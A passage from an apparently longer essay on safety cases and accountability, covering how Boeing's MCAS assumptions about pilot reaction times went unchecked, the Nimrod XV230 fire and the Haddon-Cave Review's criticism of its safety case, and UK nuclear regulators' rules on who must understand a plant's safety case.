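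The figure for "immediately" came from FAA guidance on test flights. A test pilot testing a failure has to wait before reacting, typically one second to allow for recognising the problem and three more for responding. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to treat this as a prediction of how airline pilots would behave. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it 1.08 degrees, which a pilot should be able to overcome. The first activation on the Ethiopian flight lasted nine seconds, long enough for about 2.4 degrees.

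The three-second reaction time dates from 1968 or earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The review team found no studies that supported it and several that contradicted it. In one NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. The four-second total is especially doubtful for an ordinary flight, because a test pilot knows which failure is coming and what to do about it.

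Boeing then tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser the way MCAS would, without simulating any particular cause. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. In a real aircraft, a falsely high angle-of-attack reading would also set off the stick shaker, which shakes the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The pilots in the simulator got none of these warnings, and the NTSB did not find them in the safety assessment for the stabiliser either. Somebody should have rechecked the four-second assumption at this point.

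Boeing relied on the same assumption to conclude that several MCAS activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to trim after each. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few.

Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the redesign and kept its rating. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C of its requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Both accounts may be right if pilots tried the stronger version but nobody revised the written analysis. Boeing saw no need to revise it because it had decided that high speed was the critical case.

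Boeing used at least one other number outside its original setting. It rated one MCAS failure condition as "hazardous", which limited its probability to 1 in 10 million. The safety assessment multiplied the chance of the failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would meet the limit. The review team thought the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights and that Boeing should not have used it this way.

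### Why the wider analysis missed it

Boeing did have an analysis that was supposed to look across systems, the single and multiple failure analysis. For the angle-of-attack sensors, the engineers considered only the worst case they could think of, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. They had already rated this case as catastrophic. Adding MCAS could not make the rating worse, so they did not update the analysis.

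This reasoning does not account for how MCAS changed the effect of a false reading from a single sensor. Before MCAS, such a reading was a nuisance that Boeing expected crews to manage, but with MCAS it could also move the stabiliser. The worst case was unchanged, but a milder and much more likely failure became far more dangerous. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that MCAS had invalidated earlier assumptions about how crews would respond to a false reading, and that Boeing had carried those assumptions over without formally validating them.

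Because the 737 MAX was a new version of an approved aircraft, the certification rules required Boeing to assess only what it had changed and any areas that the changes affected. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors and MCAS did not affect them, so nobody had to assess whether the sensors could affect MCAS. The review team concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule and recommended extending it to "areas affecting a change".

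The FAA had agreed to Boeing's method for developing its systems, but the review team found numerous places where the method fell short of the industry standard Boeing had chosen to meet.

The day before the Lion Air crash, different pilots flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told them to use the switches that cut power to the stabiliser. This is poor evidence for the assumption that two pilots would manage in four seconds, because the crew recovered only after several activations and with the third pilot's help. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the crews in the two accidents "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would", while noting that the board had not analysed the pilots' actions.

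### Who knew what

In 2012, about four years before Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speed, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The finding reached Boeing's hazard assessments, which record that a response slower than ten seconds was catastrophic because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from flying too fast. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing never shared the test result with the FAA, its customers or their pilots.

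Others at Boeing worried about different parts of the problem. In 2015 staff questioned the reliance on one sensor, and in 2016 they asked about false readings and whether a pilot could counteract repeated activations. Those who raised concerns included an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who acts on the FAA's behalf. Colleagues dismissed some of the concerns and did not investigate others thoroughly. Nobody told the FAA about them, and no rule specifically required anyone to do so.

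Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS, but he told the committee's staff in 2020 that he had not known at the time that it depended on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He had the authority to approve the design but did not understand what it could do, and the people asking the right questions lacked that authority. The case resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of the programmers and commanders, and it fails the tracing condition for the same reason. Teal's approval is very little evidence that anyone with authority understood the design, though it is evidence that the design went through the proper channels.

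The FAA at first kept the job of reviewing the MCAS safety documents but later delegated it to Boeing's certification unit, whose staff make findings on the FAA's behalf. That unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, and too late to influence the design. The details, including important assumptions, stayed in internal Boeing papers called coordination sheets. Even Boeing had no obvious way to check that the assumptions on those sheets still held as the design changed.

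Some FAA staff had heard about MCAS in briefings, and the review team could not see what those briefings contained. Individuals may have known more than the certification documents suggest, but separate groups received only fragments of the information. The FAA board that decided what training pilots needed had so little information that it probably could not tell anything was missing.

Probably no one at either organisation fully understood the system. Boeing relied heavily on its chief pilot and test pilots to bring the design and safety work together, and they would have had to work from the same scattered documents.

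These failures were of different kinds. Nobody knew how an ordinary crew would cope with the alarms and MCAS at once, because nobody had tried it, although a sensor specialist could have said which alarms a false reading would set off and an MCAS engineer could have said how the software would respond. Some people at Boeing knew about the slow simulator response and the worries about the single sensor, but this information did not reach those who needed it. The same is true of the low-speed extension, which Boeing never added to its certification plans.

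Evidence also suggests that Boeing deliberately withheld information. In 2013, according to the House committee, employees discussed the risk that calling MCAS a new function would bring "greater certification and training impact". On 30 March 2016, hours after senior managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. Some engineers sincerely thought that MCAS wasn't new, since a military tanker already had a version of it. Boeing wrote to the committee in September 2020 that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA and had called it new. Four months later, the company admitted in an agreement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. In 2022, a jury acquitted one of these pilots of fraud.

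### Contracts between parts of a safety case

Large safety cases have to be divided among many teams. Kelly, in *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, warns that safety objectives can then end up "falling down the cracks" because each team assumes that another is dealing with them. Kelly proposes treating each part of the safety case as a module with a published interface. The interface states what the module is meant to show, the evidence it contains, the context in which its argument holds, and everything it takes from other modules.

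When one module supplies what another needs, the teams record the agreement as a contract. The claims have to match, and the evidence and context on both sides have to be consistent. Kelly took the idea from software engineering, where programmers can rewrite the inside of a component as long as it still meets its contract. A safety team could likewise change its own analysis without reopening the whole case, but would have to go back to the other teams if the change broke a contract.

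Boeing wrote no such contracts for MCAS. If it had, its assumptions would have looked roughly like this:

| Module | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS | Unintended activation is no worse than "major" | Pilots respond within four seconds and re-trim each time; the stabiliser moves no further than Revision C allows |
| Pilot response | Pilots respond within four seconds | The only signs are the trim wheel, the control forces and the dropping nose |
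| Angle-of-attack sensors | Crews can manage one false reading | A false reading sets off alarms but does not move the stabiliser |

The gap is fairly easy to see with all three rows side by side. The guarantee about pilots holds only when there are no other alarms, but a false reading that triggers MCAS also sets off several alarms. MCAS also breaks the assumption in the last row. The contract would have been most useful when Boeing strengthened MCAS, because Revision D exceeded a limit in the first row, so someone would have had to ask the pilot-response team whether four seconds was still fast enough.

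The first two rows alone would have exposed much less. MCAS needs pilots to respond in four seconds and the pilot-response module specifies four seconds, so the contract appears to be satisfied. This match might even have made the assumption look better supported than it was. To include the sensors, someone would first have had to ask what could make MCAS act wrongly, the sort of question STPA requires analysts to ask about every controller. The certification rules gave Boeing little reason to ask it about a part it hadn't changed. Someone would also have had to notice what the simulator test left out and record it as a limit on the result, which people usually do less well than recording what they tested.

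So contracts would probably have caught the redesign, and might well have caught the missing alarms. They would have done less about information that people chose not to share, although an engineer who knew about the ten-second response would have found it harder to leave that out of a document that guaranteed a four-second response.

### What US law has required since

Congress dealt mainly with disclosure. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires airliner manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, including how it works and how it can fail. They must also submit a safety assessment of the system, even where the FAA has delegated certification work. Under these requirements, the FAA would have received the design and safety assessment of MCAS, although a regulator with 24 engineers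 would still have needed time to understand them.

The FAA took longer to change its general rule on safety assessments. An advisory group had recommended an update in 2001, and in 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review complained that manufacturers could still use "geriatric guidance". The FAA published the new rule in August 2024, effective the following month. It limits how likely a failure may be, based on how severe its effects would be, and prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. It also places more emphasis on hidden faults that could combine with later ones. Manufacturers changing an older design can sometimes still comply with an earlier version of a rule instead of the current one.

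The new limits still depend on the severity rating. If a manufacturer assumes that pilots will correct a failure in four seconds and so rates it "major", the ban on catastrophic single failures does not apply. The NTSB had addressed this problem more directly in 2019, when it recommended that manufacturers who count on a prompt response from pilots be required to consider every alert the failure could set off, and that the FAA develop tested methods for checking how pilots really respond.

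## The Nimrod safety case: signed without being understood

The people who approved the safety case for the Nimrod, a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft, mostly did not read the documents available to them, whereas the people who approved MCAS at Boeing and the FAA lacked some of the documents they needed.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled from an RAF tanker and turned towards its surveillance area in Afghanistan. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* describes what followed. Eleven minutes after refuelling, the crew had warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded on the way, killing all 14 people on board.

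The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to examine the wider causes, including the safety case. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), criticises ten people: five at the Ministry of Defence, three at the manufacturer BAE Systems and two at QinetiQ, a defence technology company. He judged them by what could reasonably have been expected of people at the time, given their rank, role and responsibilities, a standard quoted in SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*.

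### A hot pipe and a route for fuel

The fire almost certainly started in the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment low in the fuselage that the crew could not reach in flight. Haddon-Cave traced the danger to three design changes:

- In about 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct. As SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, explains, the duct carried hot air from a running engine to restart one that the crew had shut down. It ran through the bottom of the bay, close to fuel pipes.
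- In about 1979, British Aerospace added an extra air-conditioning unit that took its hot air from the duct. From then on, the duct was routinely hot throughout a flight.
- In about 1989, British Aerospace installed permanent equipment for refuelling in the air. Refuelling could force fuel out of a valve just ahead of the bay, and the fuel could run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through joints and seals.

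AAPWG's ageing-aircraft specialists call this kind of danger a zonal hazard, an unsafe interaction between systems caused by how close together they are. An engineer could check the refuelling system and the air conditioning separately and miss it.

Nobody can be sure how the fuel reached the duct, because enemy forces cut short the work at the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The RAF's Board of Inquiry thought the fuel was equally likely to have overflowed during refuelling or leaked from a fuel coupling. Haddon-Cave had newer evidence and favoured the overflow. If he was right, the valve and the duct both worked as their designers intended. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* concludes that there is at least an even chance that no part failed, which would make this the same type of accident as the one involving the A320 that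 could not use its thrust reversers.

### Four years of work

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. The Nimrod had been in service since 1969, so the writers had to reconstruct a safety argument for a design others had finished decades earlier. According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000.

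BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed the aircraft's support, carried out the third, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the Review's executive summary, which describes their roles.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Many of the open ones carried only a vague recommendation that somebody should do further work. Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire involving the cross-feed duct, was in both groups. The analysts had listed the duct that set XV230 alight, but they had not finished assessing it and had missed the route by which fuel could reach it from the refuelling valve.

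Much of what they did write was wrong. The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists several errors that bear on the fire:

| The safety case stated | On the actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| The duct was in use only while engines were starting | It supplied the extra air conditioning throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the hot ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and did not cover some sections at all |
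| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |

The Military Aviation Authority attributes the first error to a lack of input from operators and the third to a lack of input from maintainers. Maintainers could surely have corrected the other two. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, took part in the work, and very few people there knew the safety case existed. Anyone who wanted to see all of it had to use one particular computer terminal at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

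The Nimrod is a plainer failure of integration than the 737 MAX, because the RAF already had nearly all the knowledge it needed, whereas nobody had some of the essential knowledge about the MAX. Nimrod aircrew knew when the duct was hot, and maintainers knew how often couplings leaked. Earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from the valve during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further aft. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". Spending a few days at Kinloss would probably have improved the safety case more than spending another year in the archives.

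### The sign-off

BAE Systems presented its work to the project team and QinetiQ at meetings in 2004. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told an audience of nuclear engineers that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The Review found that BAE Systems gave the misleading impression that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. Haddon-Cave held three of the company's managers primarily responsible: the chief airworthiness engineer, the task leader, and the flight systems and avionics manager.

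The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully or checking them in any other way. It had given management of the task to a relatively junior person with too little supervision, had not followed its own safety management plan, and had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. Group Captain George Baber led the team. The London Review of Books describes the officer who signed as a wing commander who had since become an air commodore. The promotion fits Baber, but the Nimrod Review gives his earlier rank as group captain.

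QinetiQ also signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. It sent a poorly briefed person to the critical handover meeting, where its representatives asked no intelligent questions. The Review calls QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant" and criticises its task manager and its technical assurance manager.

Three endorsements of a safety case are worth much more than one only if the people giving them examine it separately. Three organisations stood behind the Nimrod safety case, but the project team and QinetiQ both relied on BAE Systems' account of its own work, so a single misleading presentation was enough to defeat both checks. The lanes in the brake example had the same weakness when they shared a power supply.

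The project team then had to decide what to do about the remaining hazards, and it classed H73 as "Tolerable". Baber told Army Technology that the analysis had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. In a risk table, even a catastrophic outcome can count as tolerable if it is unlikely enough, so the decision probably depended heavily on the poor estimate of how often fuel would leak.

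Reading the safety case before signing it would have exposed only some of its faults. The signers would have seen that the case was unfinished and, if they had looked up H73, that nobody had assessed that hazard properly. But a careful reader with no other knowledge of the aircraft would also have believed the case's false statements that the duct was hot only at engine start and that a fire suppression system protected the area. To discover these errors, the reader would have had to ask someone who flew or repaired Nimrods.

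This counts against the generous reading of the tracing condition, which requires only access to the full safety case. Baber had access to the reports and the authority to send people to Kinloss, so he would meet the condition without having understood the fire hazard. Nobody met it on the stricter reading. Some people at BAE Systems knew that the analysis was incomplete, but that falls short of understanding the danger the duct posed.

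### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave attributes the widespread carelessness to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as a record of something they already knew. They treated open hazards as unfinished paperwork, and busy officers would have seen little reason to read the reports closely, so the work became what he called "paper safety".

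Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a fleet has flown 300,000 hours, an invented figure, without a certain kind of fire. As a rule of thumb, dividing three by the number of hours gives the highest fire rate consistent with that record at 95% confidence. Here that is one fire every 100,000 hours, which is far too often for an accident that kills everyone on board. The rule also assumes that the aircraft and its use stay the same, but the Nimrod had gained two of its three design flaws since entering service, its couplings were ageing, and the RAF was flying it hard over Iraq and Afghanistan.

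The Nimrod's safety record already included the loss of at least three RAF aircraft: one after it struck birds, one after electrical and mechanical failures and a fire, and one that stalled during an air display.

The belief also affected how people searched. BAE Systems' analysts spent much of their effort finding old design documents, work that Haddon-Cave called archaeology. Design documents describe an aircraft as its makers intended it, so someone who relies on them will tend to conclude that the insulation is intact.

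The ministry could have corrected this if it had acted as an "intelligent customer", a term also used in British nuclear regulation for an organisation that knows enough about the work it buys to specify it, question it and judge the result. It needed to read the reports, ask how many hazards were still open, and make sure that aircrew and maintainers had contributed, but it did not need to repeat BAE Systems' analysis. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the Review's verdict that the ministry's monitoring was the "antonym of intelligent" and that it had "outsourced its thinking".

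Baber's circumstances made all this harder. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the Review's chapter on organisational causes, describes how the ministry's logistics organisation set out to cut its output costs by 20% in five years while the Nimrods flew more. A review team had warned in 1998 that shrinking resources and growing demands threatened the fleet's airworthiness, but officials dismissed this as emotive "crew-room level" comment. The ministry also removed a tier of senior officers from the chain of airworthiness responsibility above Baber, who told Haddon-Cave he felt "abandoned". Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained the failures of Baber and a colleague, Wing Commander Michael Eagles, but did not think the pressures excused them. He also criticised by name the two men who had run the logistics organisation, General Sir Sam Cowan and Air Chief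 Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger.

This division seems fair. Baber didn't choose the cuts and may not have had time to master every hazard, but he did have time to find out that 40% of them were open.

### Disputes about the Review

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), issued the day after the Review was published, BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal processes. This admission was narrower than the Review's charge of deliberate non-disclosure. According to a news report archived by News Sniffer, Haddon-Cave had described the company as "in denial" throughout his inquiry.

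The coroner who held the inquest disagreed with Haddon-Cave about the likely source of the fuel, and recommended grounding the fleet until the RAF had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave replied that the coroner's finding on the fuel did not fit the evidence, and that in recommending the grounding the coroner had misunderstood the legal test of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable. He also thought the coroner was unjustified in accusing the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety", because he saw problems of structure, culture and procedure rather than indifference. The safety case was wrong about both the leaks and the overflow, so it was in error whichever of them was right about the fuel.

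A self-published critique, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, argues that Haddon-Cave dated the ministry's decline from 1998 despite audits and senior testimony that put it earlier. It adds that Baber should have inherited a safety case that his predecessors had continuously maintained, instead of having to commission one. If so, more of the blame belongs to people the Review did not name, but that would not change what the signers had failed to read. The London Review of Books notes that the Review had no statutory powers and worked from ministry premises, which is a reason for some caution about what witnesses chose to tell it.

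Haddon-Cave's claim that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident deserves some caution. Competent analysts would very probably have recognised the fire risk, because the errors in the actual safety case were so basic. But the ministry would then have had to spend money on an old aircraft that it expected to retire, or stop flying it during two wars. The Review states that the ministry would have acted, and it might have, but it had been ignoring warnings about the Nimrod since 1998.

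### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, saw Nimrod as an example of a general fault in safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, she argued that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency of people to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and discount the rest. The writer of a safety case starts with the conclusion that the system is safe and collects support for it, whereas someone doing a hazard analysis starts with an accident and asks how it could happen. The same engineer may therefore look for insulation on a duct when writing a safety case, but for gaps in that insulation when doing a hazard analysis.

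Haddon-Cave similarly criticised military safety cases in general as self-fulfilling prophecies, but he considered them "invaluable" when people used them properly.

Peter Wilkinson, who had helped to regulate North Sea oil platforms under the safety case regime, replied to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepted that her point about confirmation bias was important, and said it was why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on challenging what operators submit. He thought she relied too heavily on Nimrod, where the model was seriously flawed, and he could find no support for her statement that accident rates were much higher in some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil. In support of safety cases, he cited a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved how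 companies identified and controlled hazards, and in some companies this was the first time anyone had thought about the operation so systematically. Wilkinson conceded that major accidents are too rare, and have too many causes, for anyone to measure the effect of safety cases with much confidence.

His reply works only if someone is able and willing to make the challenge. The Nimrod's independent adviser was supposed to do part of that job but did not read the reports.

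In *Developing compelling safety cases* (2025), Hawkins and others give an answer that depends less on outsiders. They say the writers of a good safety case must also look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim could be false, and record them beside the claims they threaten. For H73, the writers would have asked what could falsify the claim that the duct is hot only at engine start. The obvious check is whether anything else uses the duct's hot air, and the air-conditioning unit does.

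This answers Leveson's version of the objection well, though writers who are sure that an aircraft is safe will tend to think of weak objections. The exercise is likely to work best when some of the objections come from people with a reason to find them, such as those who fly in the aircraft. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, whose advice Haddon-Cave endorsed, also suggested arguing that "the risks are controlled", rather than that the system is safe, and stating where they are not yet controlled.

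Confirmation bias also explains only part of what happened. It accounts well for the imaginary fire suppression system and the signers' lack of curiosity, but BAE Systems' analysts did ask what could go wrong, and they put the duct on their list. The project would have failed in much the same way if the ministry had commissioned only a hazard analysis and then not read it.

### Duty holders and "risk cases"

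Haddon-Cave (2013) reported in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the ministry had accepted almost all of the Review's 84 recommendations. The largest change came in 2010 with the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator independent of the people who buy and fly the aircraft.

The Review also led to named duty holders in the commands that fly the aircraft. Each is personally accountable for the risk to life from flying, and must show that this risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The benefit comes more from where duty holders work than from naming them, since naming people does not give them understanding, and Baber's responsibilities had been clear enough on paper. An officer in a flying command works among people who could say when the duct is hot, and cannot easily regard the aircraft's safety as the contractor's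 business.

Haddon-Cave wanted much shorter safety cases, written in-house by the services and the regulator, with a major role for front-line maintainers and operators. He summed up his principles as SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. He also had reason to worry about cost, since consultants' fees for a second Nimrod safety case came to over £3 million. The Office for Nuclear Regulation now includes the Review's list of shortcomings in its guide for inspectors.

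He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", to remind people that they were managing risk and should not assume safety. The Military Aviation Authority's current manual still calls them safety cases and defines them as arguments that the aircraft is safe. Leveson objects to starting from that conclusion, and the new name was meant to avoid doing so.

The habits have been hard to change too. The manual reports that the regulator's own audits found people poorly understood what a robust safety case was for. Too often, the documents stored evidence without connecting it to the claim of safety. The research the regulator commissioned into the problem ended in October 2016, seven years after the Review. Some of the pressures have also returned. In NAD Group's *Remembering Nimrod XV230* (2026), published by the part of the ministry that buys and supports equipment, its director of engineering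 acknowledged "significant resource challenges" and warned that they must not distract from safety.

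## Two British regimes that say who must understand: nuclear sites and NHS software

After the Nimrod accident, the Ministry of Defence made named officers personally responsible for the risk of flying. Two sets of civilian rules in Britain also try to ensure that somebody understands a system before it runs. On a nuclear site, the organisation that holds the licence has to understand its plant. For NHS software in England, named clinicians have to approve the safety case, first at the manufacturer and then at the hospital or surgery.

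### Owning a nuclear safety case

Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge safety cases against its Safety Assessment Principles. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), ONR's draft for consultation, includes the fundamental principle that dutyholders "must demonstrate effective understanding and control of the hazards" at a site. The dutyholder is whoever the law makes responsible for safety. On a licensed site, the dutyholder is the licensee, and it cannot delegate that responsibility.

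Bloomfield generalises one of the fundamental principles to say that each person who takes a decision needs to understand its risks well enough to decide soundly and answer for the result. This is a bigger step than it looks. The tracing condition requires at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. A company could show an effective understanding of its reactor if forty engineers each understood a part, and still employ nobody who met that condition.

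ONR narrows this gap by specifying that the people in the licensee's organisation who are directly responsible for safety should own the safety case. At a working plant, this usually means the operations side. Under ONR's June 2026 guide, owners have to understand the safety case, including its assumptions and the operating limits that follow from it. They need enough technical ability to understand and act on safety work done by others, and they have to use the case to manage risk. They should also involve its users in writing it, which on the Nimrod would have meant including the aircrew and maintainers.

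Suppose a safety case assumes that operators can start a standby pump within 30 minutes. A manager who merely holds the document may cut the night shift without considering whether fewer operators can still start the pump in time. An owner in ONR's sense would check this first, because they know the 30-minute figure is an assumption about people.

Ownership can change, for instance when a design team hands a new plant to its operators. ONR treats a significant change of ownership as a safety matter in its own right, with a formal handover that the new owner has to accept. Licensees also carry out a periodic safety review, normally every ten years, to check that the safety case still describes the plant and that the plant still meets modern standards.

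### Questioning the contractor

Licensees buy in much of their safety analysis, and ONR expects them to be intelligent customers, which the ministry failed to be over the Nimrod. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) says that a licensee must be able to check that the contractors preparing a safety case are qualified, follow a suitable method, and use the right data and assumptions. The licensee should also know enough to see the limits of the analysis and to challenge it.

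ONR also expects the licensee to be able to lead the presentation of the safety case arguments, although its staff need not be able to do the detailed analysis. This is a sensible standard, because someone who presents an argument to a sceptical inspector must explain why the evidence supports the claim, and probably what would happen if an assumption failed. Elgin recognises understanding by these abilities, and a person can sign a safety case without either. A fluent speaker could still get by with a rehearsed summary if the inspector's questions are not searching enough.

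The intelligent customer capability belongs to the licensee as a whole, and ONR expects a number of trained people to hold the role and know that they hold it. These people can include contractors who work inside the organisation under its training and procedures. The board is the "ultimate" intelligent customer, and its members should be trained for this.

ONR lists cases in which decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to events or near misses, including the construction of reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, the Buncefield oil depot explosion of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010. These cases are a good reason to have the rule, but they are not evidence that licensees who follow it understand their contractors' work. Testing that would require comparing what the licensees' staff could explain.

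### Keeping the reasons for forty years

The World Nuclear Association's *Implementation of the Design Authority Within a Nuclear Operating Organization* (2017) starts from the fact that a plant will run for 40 years or more, probably longer than the careers of the people who designed it and those who operate it. During that time engineers will replace parts and change procedures, and each change could undermine a safety feature whose purpose nobody remembers.

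*Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (2003), known as INSAG-19, is a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It defines the responsibilities of designers, operators and regulators. IAEA safety requirements call for a formally designated entity, inside the operating organisation, responsible for the safety of the design. INSAG-19 calls this entity the design authority, as the World Nuclear Association's *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation of Nuclear Fleets* explains.

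ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025) turns the idea into a working part of a company. The design authority is independent of operations and has a reporting line to the board. It can reject a proposed change to the design, and it can recommend that operators suspend work if they may be compromising safety. ONR expects it to be capable of understanding the whole design and the whole safety case. At a minimum its knowledge should include:

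- a detailed understanding of why the design is as it is
- the research behind the design, and the assumptions at each step
- the design calculations, with the ability to reproduce them if needed
- what operating experience implies for the design.

The first item would have mattered in the brake example, because a design authority would have received the factory's request to share one power supply, and someone there would have had the job of knowing why there were two. ONR also tells its inspectors to check that licensees capture the informal knowledge of key individuals, plan for their succession, and have cover if one of them leaves suddenly.

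According to slides from the 24th annual symposium of INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, an owner-operator is unlikely to be able to design the plant itself, which raises the question of how its design authority can approve a new design from somebody else. ONR's answer is to let the licensee assign detailed knowledge of some systems to "Responsible Designers", often the firms that built them. The design authority must still know enough to understand the designers' results and what they mean for the rest of the plant. The contract should require the designers to maintain their expertise and let the licensee inspect it, and the licensee needs a plan in case a designer goes bankrupt or is taken over.

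This is a reasonable answer, but it means that the licensee's understanding partly depends on its right to ask the designer. ONR accepts that licensees will normally meet the requirement to reproduce calculations through a close relationship with the designer. If the designer's specialists leave while the contract is still in force, the licensee may find out only when it needs them. According to the INCOSE slides, INSAG-19 makes the design authority responsible for recovering design knowledge as well as preserving it, so INSAG evidently expected some of it to be lost.

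The arrangement comes close to meeting the tracing condition but does not quite require that it be met. ONR regards the design authority as the collective capability of several post holders, with a head who oversees the whole. A good head would know the design well enough to predict what a change would do, and would expect to answer for approving it. But the operations side normally owns the safety case, so the person who best understands the design may not be the person who accepts the risk. The programmers and commanders in the weapons example are divided in the same way. The division does less harm on a nuclear site because the design authority can say no, and because ONR expects the owner to understand the safety case too.

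### What the Fingleton review found

All this produces a lot of paperwork. In 2025 the prime minister asked John Fingleton, an economist, to lead a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce on how to build civil and defence nuclear projects faster and more cheaply without compromising safety. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) concluded that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build them, and that regulation was central to this decline. Fingleton wanted licensees to shorten and simplify their safety cases and reuse them to run their plants, instead of producing them as "a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

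He explains that the paperwork accumulates because companies do extra analysis or add extra equipment when they expect arguing with the regulator to cost more. Their suppliers make the same calculation, based on what they assume the regulator wants. Companies short of experts are especially likely to treat the regulator's guidance as a list of requirements, because defending a departure from it takes someone who knows the plant well.

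One of his examples is a radiation dose target. ONR's existing principles include a "basic safety objective" of 0.02 millisieverts a year for a member of the public outside a site in normal operation. Government guidance treats a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable, and the standard model of radiation harm puts the risk of death at 5% per sievert:

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts.

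The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, which is 135 times ONR's figure of 0.02. ONR meant inspectors to stop pressing for improvements at that level, but Fingleton found that companies and regulators both treated it as a target. The model behind the figure is also very uncertain at such low doses. A company would have to know where the figure came from to argue about it, and would otherwise design to meet it.

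Two cases from the assessment of a Japanese-designed reactor show the choice companies face between changing a design and arguing against the change. In one, the designers added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. In the other, some inspectors objected to the position of the spent fuel pool, citing a limit on lifting heights at Sizewell B, a plant with a fundamentally different design. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after an argument that took significant time and money. But the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months on one programme by arguing for proportionate earthquake protection.

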